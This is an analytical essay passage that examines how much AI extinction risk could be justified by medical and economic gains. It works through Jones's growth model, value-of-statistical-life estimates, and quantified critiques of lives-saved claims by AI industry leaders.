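The argument is weaker for anyone who feels that a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones doesn't measure how strong this instinct is, but if extinction is k times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, every break-even risk falls by a factor of k. For k = 3, the 29.0% becomes 9.7%, and the 4.9% for growth alone becomes 1.6%. The health gain remains about as important relative to growth, but it no longer justifies a risk of one in four.

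Another difficulty is that a year gained may be worth less than a year lost. Extinction takes away years people already expect to have, whereas medicine adds years after them. Jones values both equally, apart from discounting. Hall and Jones briefly consider an alternative in which the value of a life is proportional to x^α, where x is life expectancy. If α is below 1, each additional year adds less than the one before. They show that health should take up a growing share of spending even if α is close to zero.

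The break-even risk is less robust. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy multiplies the value of a life by 2^α. This gives a break-even risk of 50% for α = 1, 29% for α = 0.5 and only 7% for α = 0.1. People who think a life of 100 years contains nearly everything worth having should therefore accept much less risk, even though they agree that death from AI and death from cancer are equally bad.

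### What the halving assumes

Jones picks the halved mortality rate as an illustration rather than deriving it from medical evidence, and he calls it a large change. Whether medicine could achieve it is a biological question, but how it enters the model also matters.

Halving mortality doubles life expectancy only if the risk of dying is the same at every age, an assumption that Hall and Jones also make and call "simple but unrealistic". Among adults, the actual death rate doubles about every eight years. Halving it for everyone would give a 60-year-old the risks of a 52-year-old and add about eight years to a life, whereas Jones's model adds a hundred. With a 1% discount rate and constant consumption, eight extra years justify an extinction risk of about 14% for a 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years, and about 6% for a newborn who expects to live 80. To add a hundred years this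 way, medicine would have to divide the death rate at every age by more than 5,000, which amounts to stopping ageing.

In the model, mortality also falls on the day people begin using AI. In practice, researchers would first have to find treatments, test them and make them available, while the danger could arrive much sooner. Jones now expects something like this, because of the weak links he describes in his 2026 essay. A Princeton summary of a talk on his work with Tonetti suggests that explosive growth could take 75 years to arrive.

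The following table shows what happens for γ = 2 if the whole extinction risk comes at the start and the benefit comes later. Growth stays at 2% and mortality at 1% until the benefit arrives.

| Delay before the benefit | Break-even risk, 10% growth only | Break-even risk, halved mortality only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 25.8% |
| 15 years | 2.7% | 20.6% |
| 50 years | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| 75 years | 0.3% | 7.4% |

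Delay reduces the value of longer lives less than it reduces the value of higher incomes. Ordinary growth makes people richer in the meantime, so a later boost to their incomes is worth less to them, but a longer life remains just as desirable. Halving mortality 75 years from now would still be worth more than 10% growth starting tomorrow. However, this comparison adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Most of today's adults would be dead before mortality fell, so they would have faced the risk of extinction without gaining longer lives.

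The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only half the population received it, the average gain would be half as large, and the break-even risk for halved mortality alone would fall from 25.8% to 14.8%. People without access would face the same danger with no medical benefit, a conflict of interest that the average would not show.

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year but mortality would stay at 1% forever. This credits AI with medical progress that might happen anyway. If ordinary research would eventually lower mortality to 0.75%, and we treat that improvement as immediate too, the value of the future without AI rises from 325 to 373. The break-even risk for halved mortality and 10% growth then falls from 29.0% to 18.5%.

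A safer kind of AI might also be part of the baseline. In his 2025 talk, Jones raises the possibility of focusing on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research. If such a system could halve mortality without endangering humanity, the more dangerous AI would add only faster growth. That growth would raise the value of the future from 438.1 to 458.0, which justifies an extinction risk of at most 4.3%. A large medical benefit therefore justifies a large risk only if people can't get it more safely.

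### Longer lives or more people

Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a birth rate of 1%, the population is constant without AI but grows by 0.5% a year with it, doubling about every 139 years. Readers who don't think a larger population is better in itself may suspect that the high break-even risk comes from the extra people.

Jones replies with an example in which N people are born each year, each lives for exactly LE years, and nobody discounts the future. Expected welfare is then

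W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

If AI doubles life expectancy, the population doubles once and then stays constant. The break-even extinction risk is 50%, even though AI causes no additional births and the population grows only because each person lives longer.

His example leaves out discounting, but the reply holds with discounting too. Suppose again that the number of births per year is fixed, and that the discount rate is 1%. Halving mortality raises the value of each life, current or future, from 50 to 66.7 discounted years. The total therefore rises by a third, and the break-even risk is 25%, the same as when the population kept growing. Someone who cares only about their own future and discounts it at 1% would reach the same figure. In the 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones likewise reports that his main results hold whether lower mortality speeds up population growth or people have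 fewer children to compensate.

The pseudonymous blogger harsimony makes the opposite complaint in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. He finds it silly to assume that AI could double lifespans but leave the birth rate unchanged, and he replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth. If AI raises this rate from 1% to 2% a year and makes consumption infinite, he reports a break-even risk of 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's version. This result is plausible, since Jones's formula gives 54% if the faster population growth lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1%.

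harsimony isn't comfortable with the result, because the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth and can even exceed 100%. He therefore tries to make additional people count for less when there are already many. One version uses the logarithm of the population and supposedly lowers the break-even risk to 36%, but this doesn't hold up. The formula in the post gives more than 50% for the same growth rates. It also sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the existence of everyone now alive is worth no more than extinction.

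In harsimony's most cautious version, the value of additional people falls so quickly that they hardly matter, and the break-even risk is 8%. This is close to the 7.1% Jones finds for infinite consumption without medical progress. But harsimony measures the health benefit only by how much it enlarges the population, so when he stops valuing extra people, he also stops valuing a second century of life for those who already exist, which is what most of them would want from the technology.

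## Putting a money value on longer and healthier lives

Jones represents all medical progress with a single mortality rate, and uses the value of a statistical life only to set the value of life relative to consumption. Health economists use the same value to price particular advances, such as a fall in cancer deaths or slower ageing, and their totals run to tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars. These totals are an obvious way to express what AI could do for medicine, but they are based on the prices people put on very small risks of death.

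### From risky jobs to the value of a year

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Economists compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, adjusting for skill and education, to estimate how much extra pay goes with extra risk. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, give the example of workers who want $500 more a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident. That makes the value of a statistical life $500 × 10,000, or $5 million.

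The alternative is to ask people what they would pay for a lower risk, as in the EPA example. Surveys can cover illnesses and people without jobs, but respondents don't have to pay the sums they name, and they often name almost the same sum for a large reduction in risk as for a small one. Wages reflect real decisions, though workers may misjudge the danger, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind risk less than other people do.

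The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million for each death prevented in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS started with a midpoint of $9 million in 2013, taken from a literature review, and has since raised it for inflation and income growth. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated 2026) gives a similar central value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. HHS's threefold range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the closeness of the two departments' central values.

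To value a single year of life, HHS divides $14.1 million by the number of years a 40-year-old has left. That number averages 40.7, but discounting at 3% reduces it to 23.1, which makes a year worth about $611,000. Discounting at 7% reduces it to 13.7, which makes a year worth $1.03 million. Without discounting, a year is worth about $346,000.

These choices affect the growth models too. If Jones had used DOT's 2023 value of $13.2 million with his consumption figure of $56,000 for that year, a year of life would be worth 5.9 years of consumption, close to his original six. Dividing the $13.2 million by 23.1 discounted years instead of 40 would raise this to 10.2 and, for γ = 2, lower the highest risk that any rise in income could justify from 14% to 9%.

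### What past and future medical progress is worth

A year of life is worth more than a year's income because people also value their free time, and because they would pay more for most of what they consume than it costs them. Murphy and Topel write the value of a year as

v = y + c × Φ,

where y is income plus the value of free time, c is consumption plus the value of free time, and Φ is the extra benefit people get from each dollar of c beyond the dollar itself. For a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000, they set both y and c to $120,000. With Φ = 2.11, a year of his life is worth about $373,000.

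They choose their inputs so that the value of a statistical life averages $6.3 million between the ages of 25 and 55, the figure the EPA used at the time. The value of a year of life peaks around age 50 and falls by more than half by 80, since people consume less as their health declines. A person's remaining life is worth about $7 million at age 30, $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70.

To value a medical advance, Murphy and Topel calculate how much it raises a person's chance of being alive at each later age, multiply that by the value of a year at that age, discount the results and add them up. They then total this value for all Americans, including those not yet born. By this method, the fall in mortality between 1970 and 2000 was worth $95 trillion. A further 10% fall in deaths from all causes would be worth $18.5 trillion, while a 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth almost $500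 billion and a cure for cancer about $50 trillion, all in 2004 dollars.

The estimates for future progress leave out the cost of developing and providing treatments, which can be large. Between 1970 and 2000, the present value of American health spending rose by about $35 trillion, which reduces the gain from $95 trillion to $61 trillion. In the 1990s, the extra spending on women exceeded the value of their added years of life at every age except infancy. Murphy and Topel note that better quality of life, which this comparison leaves out, may have made up for this.

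Their results also depend on two poorly known quantities. One is how far consumption would have to fall before a person would rather be dead, and they know of no formal evidence on this. The other is how readily people shift consumption from one year to another, which in the standard utility function equals one divided by γ. Across the values they consider plausible, their estimate for a year of the 50-year-old's life runs from $169,000 to $731,000. Fixing the value of a statistical life narrows this range, and readers who prefer a value other than $6.3 million can scale the totals up or down.

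Murphy and Topel use 0.8 for the second quantity, which implies a γ of 1.25, though their figure applies to a mixture of consumption and leisure. In Jones's second model, growth of 10% a year would justify an extinction risk of 17% with that γ, compared with 4.9% if γ is 2. The studies Murphy and Topel cite disagree about the quantity's value. Data on total consumption suggest a value close to zero, which implies a very high γ, while data on individual households suggest a value slightly above 1, which implies a γ slightly below 1.

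Past gains in health seem to have mattered less, relative to gains in living standards, than the halved mortality in Jones's model. Murphy and Topel cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that better health and higher living standards since 1950 have been worth about the same to Americans.

### Why healthy years and longer lives raise each other's value

Longer life and better health each make the other more valuable. Suppose a person expects 80 years at an average of 85% of full health, which amounts to 68 healthy years. Living 10% longer would add 6.8 healthy years, and so would being 10% healthier. Both would add 14.3, which is 0.7 more than the sum of the separate gains.

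Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, build this interaction into a version of Murphy and Topel's model, using an average value of a statistical life of $11.5 million. They start from an American life expectancy of 78.9 years, equivalent to 68.5 years in full health, and calculate what people would pay for further gains. The table shows their results for a 40-year-old.

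| Change | First extra year | Tenth extra year | Thirtieth extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life, with health declining as it does now | $199,400 | $149,100 | $74,300 |
| Better health, with the same length of life | $429,700 | $331,600 | – |
| Slower ageing, which brings both | $333,900 | $286,300 | $189,600 |

In the middle row, an extra year means a year of healthy life expectancy. It is worth more than a year of extra lifespan because much of the improvement comes earlier, while an extra year at the end of life is distant and usually spent in poor health. For the same reasons, the thirtieth year of longer life is worth little more than a third as much as the first. With slower ageing, the thirtieth year is worth more than half as much as the first. Multiplying the value of one extra year by a hundred would therefore greatly overstate the value of the doubled lifespans in Jones's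 model.

Progress against one disease also raises the value of progress against others. Murphy and Topel explain that a cancer treatment is worth little to someone who is sure to die of a heart attack first, and they estimate that the fall in mortality between 1970 and 2000 made further medical progress 18% more valuable. This favours treatments that act on several diseases at once. Scott and colleagues simulate the diabetes drug metformin and find that it could be worth as much as eradicating cancer or dementia. However, the simulation uses data from older men with diabetes, and larger trials have yet to confirm the effect.

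For the United States as a whole, they value a slowdown in ageing that adds one year to life expectancy at $37.6 trillion, of which $29.7 trillion goes to people already alive. Ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. These totals are hard to reconcile with their values for individuals. The lowest value they report for a first extra year from slower ageing is $178,700, at birth. Multiplying that by about 325 million Americans gives $58 trillion, nearly twice their figure for living people. They don't explain the gap in the main text.

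Murphy and Topel's results are closer to the published total of $38 trillion. They value a 10% fall in all deaths, which adds a little over a year to life expectancy, at $18.5 trillion. Scaling that to a value of $11.5 million per life gives about $34 trillion. So "tens of trillions of dollars" is a reasonable summary of the value of one extra year, but the second digit of the $38 trillion is not very reliable.

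An earlier study by Dana Goldman and co-authors valued 2.2 extra years of life at only $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. After adjusting for the different age group, discount rate and value of life, Scott and colleagues get $21 trillion for a similar gain. They attribute the remaining threefold difference to timing, because they assume ageing slows at once, while Goldman's team assumed it slows gradually. A 2026 review, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, reports a 270-fold difference between the two studies. Dividing $38 trillion by a single year's share of $7.1 trillion spread over 50 years gives roughly that figure, but this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

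The values are easier to judge as a share of income. In *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, Scott, Ashwin and colleagues estimate for a range of countries that one more year of life expectancy is worth about 4 to 5% of GDP every year.

### A fall in mortality, valued year by year

The table covers a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 1% of whom die each year. New treatments lower the death rate by a further 0.02 percentage points each year from 2027 to 2031, leaving it a tenth lower than before. The table multiplies the number of deaths prevented each year by HHS's central value for that year and discounts the result to 2026 at 3%. It ignores the small growth in population.

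| Year | Deaths prevented | Value per life | Value in that year | Value discounted to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20,000 | $14.3 million | $286 billion | $278 billion |
| 2028 | 40,000 | $14.4 million | $576 billion | $543 billion |
| 2029 | 60,000 | $14.6 million | $876 billion | $802 billion |
| 2030 | 80,000 | $14.8 million | $1,184 billion | $1,052 billion |
| 2031 | 100,000 | $14.9 million | $1,490 billion | $1,285 billion |
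| Total | 300,000 | | $4,412 billion | $3,960 billion |

The total is about $4 trillion, or $40,000 per inhabitant. HHS's low and high values would give $1.9 trillion and $6 trillion. The total depends even more on how long the survivors live. The $14.1 million value is for a 40-year-old with 23.1 discounted years left. For treatments that mostly help old people, the total falls to about $1.5 trillion if each person gains ten years and to about $330 billion if each gains two.

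Extinction in 2026 would kill all 100 million people in the same country, a loss of $1,410 trillion at $14.1 million per life. The gain of $3.96 trillion would balance a 0.28% risk of extinction. HHS's low and high values give the same 0.28%, because the value of a life multiplies both the gain and the loss and cancels out. If the survivors gain only ten years each, and the average inhabitant has as long left to live as a 40-year-old, the break-even risk is 0.10%.

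Longer and healthier lives need a money value only when AI also raises incomes or when the treatments are expensive. The example stops after five years. A longer one would include benefits to people not yet born, and the loss from extinction would then have to include their lives too.

### Why the price of a small risk fails for a large one

Multiplying a risk by the value of a life causes little error in the example because the risk is only a fraction of a percent. For a 50% risk of death, with a year of life worth six years of consumption, the same calculation implies that a person would give up 300% of their consumption for life to avoid that risk, which is impossible.

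Jones's utility function for γ = 2 gives possible answers. Today's consumption is 1 and its utility is 6. Someone who faces a risk p of immediate death has an expected utility of 6 × (1 − p). To avoid the risk, they would give up a share x of their consumption until the utility of what remains is equally low:

7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6 × (1 − p).

Solving for x gives

x = 6p/(1 + 6p).

This never exceeds six sevenths, even for certain death.

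But AI raises a different question, because it would offer people more consumption in return for accepting a risk. If y is the smallest proportional increase they would accept, then

(1 − p) × (7 − 1/(1 + y)) = 6,

and therefore

1 + y = (1 − p)/(1 − 7p).

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most a person would give up to avoid it | Least extra consumption they would need to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
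| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | No amount is enough |

Multiplication overstates what people would pay to escape a large risk and understates what they would need to accept one. For a 10% risk, it implies that 60% more consumption is fair compensation. In Jones's model, people would want three times their current consumption, and above the ceiling of 14% no income would be enough.

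The job and product risks that economists study are at the top of the table, where the choice of utility function hardly matters. With γ = 1, people would give up 45% of their consumption to avoid a 10% risk, and would accept that risk in exchange for 95% more consumption. At a 0.1% risk, both figures are again 0.6%.

### Income, age and quality-adjusted years

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. If it is $14.1 million for an average American, it would be about $280,000 for someone with a fiftieth of that income. In Murphy and Topel's model, the value of a year of life rises by at least 1.33% for each 1% rise in income, which would bring the second figure below $80,000. A worldwide total in dollars would therefore give one American death the same weight as 50 to 180 deaths in the poorest countries.

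A lower value of life in poor countries reflects what people there can afford to pay for safety, but it is a bad measure of how much their lives matter. The problem is smaller within a single country, where a low value of life reduces both the health benefit and the cost of extinction. In a global sum, a treatment for a disease of rich countries could outweigh one that saves far more people in poor countries. An analyst can avoid this by using the same value of life everywhere, but can then no longer claim that the figures come from people's own choices.

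Age causes a similar conflict. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance from 2024 that had valued a child's life at $26 million in some calculations, twice the value of an adult's. The commission objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them with parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. It went back to one value for all ages. The notice also mentions the 2003 outcry over the EPA's "senior discount" to the value of the lives of people over 65.

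Assigning the same value to every life, regardless of age, puts a very high value on each year late in life. An 80-year-old American has about 8.4 years left, so $14.1 million per life comes to $1.7 million per year, almost five times the undiscounted figure for a 40-year-old. In Murphy and Topel's model, by contrast, a year at 80 is worth less than half as much as a year at 50. Since most deaths in rich countries occur in old age, the choice between these approaches can change the estimated value of better medicine several times over.

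Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) do not depend on income, because a year in good health counts as one QALY whether the person is rich or poor. HHS estimates that a 40-year-old has 40.7 years left to live, or 33.6 QALYs. That person would lose all 33.6 to extinction and gain five from a treatment that added five healthy years, so Bostrom can compare the two without using a value of a statistical life.

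QALYs leave out higher incomes, so anyone who wants to include growth has to put a price on a QALY, which relies on the same research. Kearsley gives $726,000, which is $14.1 million divided by the 19.5 QALYs that the 40-year-old has left after discounting. QALYs also count an extra year for a disabled or chronically ill person as less than a year for a healthy one. Murphy and Topel quote the EPA's scientific advisers, who found in 2000 that no published study showed such people were willing to pay less for a longer life. In Murphy and Topel's own model, a lifelong disability doesn't change the value of extra years, although the person would still pay to be rid of it.

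### The case for using money values

The main argument for using the value of a statistical life is that it is based partly on decisions with real consequences. A worker who turns down a dangerous job gives up pay, and millions of such decisions are better evidence of what life is worth than an economist's opinion. The method also measures faster growth, fewer cancer deaths and a small additional risk of disaster in the same unit. Because its assumptions are numbers, critics can replace the ones they reject and see how much the answer changes.

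The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that the EPA announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting a money value on certain health effects of ozone and small particles, because the estimates were too uncertain. The agency still puts a money value on the costs of pollution rules, so those health benefits now count for nothing in its calculation. It would be the same mistake to leave medical progress out of a comparison of AI's benefits and risks because nobody can price it exactly.

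## Lives-saved claims and optimistic essays

Health economists can estimate the value of a medical advance only if they have a prediction of its size. The best-known predictions about AI and health come from people who build or finance AI. These people promise cures for cancer, or for every disease, but rarely say how likely the cures are or how much extinction risk they would justify.

### Amodei's compressed century

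In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He expects biology and medicine to advance as far in those years as they would in 50 to 100 years with human researchers alone.

Amodei bases this roughly tenfold speed-up on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He concludes that talent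 is scarce and that much more of it would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some must follow others. His examples are all successes, so they reveal little about how many equally able people searched for something similar and found nothing.

Amodei then lists what this progress might bring, including prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, at least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He admits he used no rigorous method to draw up the list.

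Amodei extrapolates the doubled lifespan from the 20th century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years. He considers another doubling to be on trend, though he concedes that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing early deaths. A further gain of 35 years, to 110, would fit the same history just as well. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but even a 50% increase is well short of a doubling.

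The trend he cites doesn't fully support his cancer figure. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and he infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that pace, the death rate would be 78% lower by 2100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years.

Amodei has since repeated the prediction. In September, Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported that he expects AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November, he gave ten years for major diseases, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. Patrika News' *AI कंपनियों के CEO का दावा* (2026) names cancer, heart disease and mental illness, and adds that experts disagree with him. In the 2024 essay, the five to ten years start once powerful AI exists.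 In these reports they start now, so the two versions match only if powerful AI has already arrived or is about to.

### Andreessen, Hassabis and Altman on lives and cures

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues against caution by claiming that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI can fix. Car crashes account for about 1.2 million deaths a year, roughly 2% of the total, and friendly fire kills very few people. He doesn't estimate how many lives AI would save, by when, or with what probability. He mentions "existential risk" only as one of the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization against technology.

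A reply in Fortune (2023) questions whether anyone is seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and raises the issue of the lives AI could end. Andreessen's accusation applies to building AI as well as delaying it. If delaying AI kills the people it would have saved, then the average number of people killed by building it is the probability that it causes extinction times the world's population. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% probability gives 82 million deaths, more than occur in a year from all causes.

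Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures, has made several versions of the claim that AI could end disease. In a 2025 interview for CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He also said designing a drug, which takes ten years on average, might take months or even weeks. Soon afterwards he wrote online that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease". ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* reproduces the post, which doesn't say when this might happen.

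The Verge columnist Victoria Song reports that Demis Hassabis still spoke of "one day solving all disease" at Google's 2026 developer conference. He made narrower claims elsewhere that year. Fortune (2026) quotes his belief that drug discovery can become "1,000 times more efficient", and reports that Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where he is working on this, was still doing preclinical tests of its cancer drugs. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* quotes him describing the aim as a technology that cures "hundreds of diseases". That is far fewer than all diseases, though a few hundred of the most common ones could account for most deaths. Faster drug design also doesn't translate directly into lives saved, since a drug designed in a week may not work, or may treat a disease that rarely kills.

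Hassabis also said in April 2026 that, if it had been up to him, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, built more scientific tools and "maybe cured cancer". Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* reports his regret that commercial pressure drew AI companies into a race to build chatbots instead. His remark is hypothetical, but it contradicts Andreessen's assumption that slower AI must mean later cures. The path he describes also resembles Jones's alternative of focusing on narrow medical AI.

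Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has made vaguer claims. At the launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, he predicted that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post from September 2025, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure cancer, but he didn't estimate how many patients would live longer.

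| Claim | Size of the benefit | Date | Baseline | Chance of success | Risk set against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Lifespan of 150, cancer down 95% | 5–10 years after powerful AI | 50–100 years of human research | Not given | No figure |
| Andreessen, 2023 | "Lives" | None | AI without any slowdown | Not given | Dismissed |
| Hassabis, 2025 | All disease | Possibly within a decade | Only for drug design | Not given | Misuse and loss of control, no figure |
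| Altman, 2025 | A cure for cancer | None | None | "Maybe" | None |

### How many lives a cure would save

A claim about lives saved needs four numbers:

deaths averted = D × p × r × Y.

D is the number of deaths a year from some cause, p is the share that new medicine could prevent, and r is the share of patients who receive it. Y is how many years earlier the medicine arrives because of AI, so it already accounts for progress without AI. If ordinary research would have found the same treatment ten years later, only the deaths prevented in those ten years count as AI's benefit.

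D can be at most the total number of deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Cancer causes about 10 million of these. The table compares a claim about all deaths with several claims about cancer. Two of the cancer claims use Amodei's 95% reduction, one with all patients treated and the other with half treated, which is his guess for the poorest countries.

| Claim | Deaths a year | Share preventable | Share reached | Years sooner | Deaths averted |
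|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves everyone who dies | 62 million | 100% | 100% | 10 | 620 million |
| Cancer almost eliminated, all patients treated | 10 million | 95% | 100% | 10 | 95 million |
| Cancer almost eliminated, half of patients treated | 10 million | 95% | 50% | 10 | 47.5 million |
| A better cancer drug, half of patients treated | 10 million | 20% | 50% | 10 | 10 million |
| The same drug, but only two years sooner | 10 million | 20% | 50% | 2 | 2 million |

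"AI will save millions of lives" would describe any of these rows, even though the first total is 310 times the last. To reach 620 million, AI would have to prevent every death from old age, accidents, murder and war, everywhere on Earth, from the first day.

The formula also assumes that deaths would stay constant without AI. This matters little over ten years. If cancer deaths were already falling by 2% a year, the ten-year total would be about 9% lower. Over 90 years, the longest head start Amodei's figures allow, the total would be less than half as large. Population growth and ageing, however, increase the number of deaths.

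With Y set to 1, the formula gives the number of deaths caused by a one-year delay, which is what Andreessen's accusation is about. The number is 1 million for the better cancer drug and 62 million if AI would save everyone. The larger figure is 0.76% of the world's population. Counting deaths alone, a year's delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the extinction probability by more than 0.76 percentage points. For the cancer drug, a reduction of about 0.01 points would be enough.

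### Deaths averted, deaths postponed and years gained

Medicine can only postpone death. A patient who survives cancer at 70 will die of something else later, so the value of preventing the cancer death depends on how much longer the patient lives as a result.

Suppose a new treatment saves 1 million people a year from a disease, and each of them lives for another ten years. In the first ten years, 10 million fewer people die. After that, the treatment still saves 1 million people a year, but 1 million earlier patients die of other causes each year, so annual deaths return to their original level. The count of deaths averted still rises by 1 million a year. The table shows the results after 30 years if each patient gains two, ten or 50 years.

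| After 30 years | Each patient gains 2 years | Each gains 10 years | Each gains 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the disease averted | 30 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| Patients still alive because of the treatment | 2 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Life-years gained so far | 58 million | 250 million | 450 million |
| Life-years these patients will gain in total | 60 million | 300 million | 1,500 million |

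Adding up claims about separate diseases makes the confusion worse. Someone saved from cancer at 70 and from a heart attack at 75 counts as two lives saved, though they are one person living longer.

The bottom row is the one to compare with extinction. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 328 billion life-years altogether. Gaining another 300 million life-years justifies an extinction risk of about 0.09%. The break-even risk is 0.02% if patients gain two years each and 0.5% if they gain 50, although each case would be reported as 30 million lives saved.

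The claim that AI would save everyone who dies is ambiguous in the same way. If it means every death comes ten years later, the average person has 50 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk is 20%. If it means nobody dies again, the gain is unlimited and the break-even risk approaches 100%. The figure of 62 million deaths a year is the same under both readings.

### Turning Amodei's essay into a break-even risk

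Amodei's prediction is easier to convert because he states a lifespan. He predicts that it will double from 75 to 150 years, which is close to Jones's assumption that mortality halves. With a 1% discount rate and constant consumption, the doubled lifespan justifies an extinction risk of 29%, and halved mortality justifies 25%. The difference is small enough to use Jones's model directly. In that model, halved mortality alone raises the value of the future from 325 to 438.1 for γ = 2, which justifies a risk of 25.8%.

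This treats the doubling as certain. Suppose instead that it has a probability q of happening, and that mortality otherwise stays as it would have been without AI. The break-even risk is then

δ* = 1 − U₀/(U₀ + q × (U₁ − U₀)).

If humanity survives, the expected value of the future with AI for q = 30% is 325 + 0.3 × 113.1 = 358.9. The break-even risk falls to 9.5%. The 30% is only an example, because Amodei gives no probability and warns that everything he predicts could easily be wrong.

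His timetable lowers the result further. He expects the medical progress to take five to ten years, while the danger may come as soon as powerful AI exists. He also says human biologists would have made the same progress in 50 to 100 years. If the doubled lifespan is part of that progress, AI brings it forward by 45 to 90 years and should get no credit for the time after that.

| When mortality halves with AI | When it halves without AI | Break-even risk if certain | Break-even risk at a 30% chance |
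|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Never | 25.8% | 9.5% |
| After 10 years | Never | 22.3% | 7.9% |
| After 10 years | After 100 years | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| After 5 years | After 50 years | 14.1% | 4.7% |

The same sentence about living to 150 can support a much higher break-even risk. Living to 150 would give the average person 115 more years instead of 40. If only people alive today count and future years are not discounted, the break-even risk is 65% when the prediction is certain and 36% when it has a 30% chance of coming true.

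How the 30% affects the break-even risk depends on what it refers to. The break-even risk falls only if people might build an AI that is just as dangerous but doesn't lengthen their lives much, so doubts about the biology lower it. Doubts about whether powerful AI will ever exist don't change it, because without powerful AI there would be neither the benefit nor the danger.

None of these figures includes Amodei's hopes for poor countries. In what he calls a dream scenario, their economies grow by 20% a year. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, now about $2,000, would reach about $12,400 in ten years if the population stayed constant. With γ = 1, an immediate and permanent rise from $2,000 to that income would justify an extinction risk of 38%. For an average American, the same proportional rise would justify a risk of only 23%.

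### The case for leaving numbers out

Amodei says nobody can know the effects of powerful AI with any precision, so he offers what he hopes are educated guesses. He thinks a concrete picture advances the discussion more than a heavily hedged one. He also wants to show what is at stake. He argues that fear of disaster motivates people, but that they also need hope and a world worth fighting for. Describing a child who never hears of anyone dying of cancer serves that purpose better than a table of break-even risks. He suggests that experts in biology, economics and other fields write a better-informed version.

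Amodei gives figures for the benefits, including a lifespan of 150 and a 95% fall in cancer, but doesn't say how confident he is in them, so readers who need a probability have to supply their own. Uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range, as the US health department does for the value of a life. Even a probability of 10% to 50% for the doubled lifespan would be informative. In Jones's model with immediate benefits, that range gives break-even risks between 3.4% and 14.8%.

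The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related complaint about Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, Amodei is sceptical of theoretical arguments that AI will destroy humanity, because in his experience clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out wrong. Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that if this experience justifies optimism, Amodei should set out the reasoning in detail. The same scepticism could apply to Amodei's own story of a century of medical progress in a decade. He could answer that this story relies on long historical trends, but his figures for lifespan and cancer both exceed what those trends imply.

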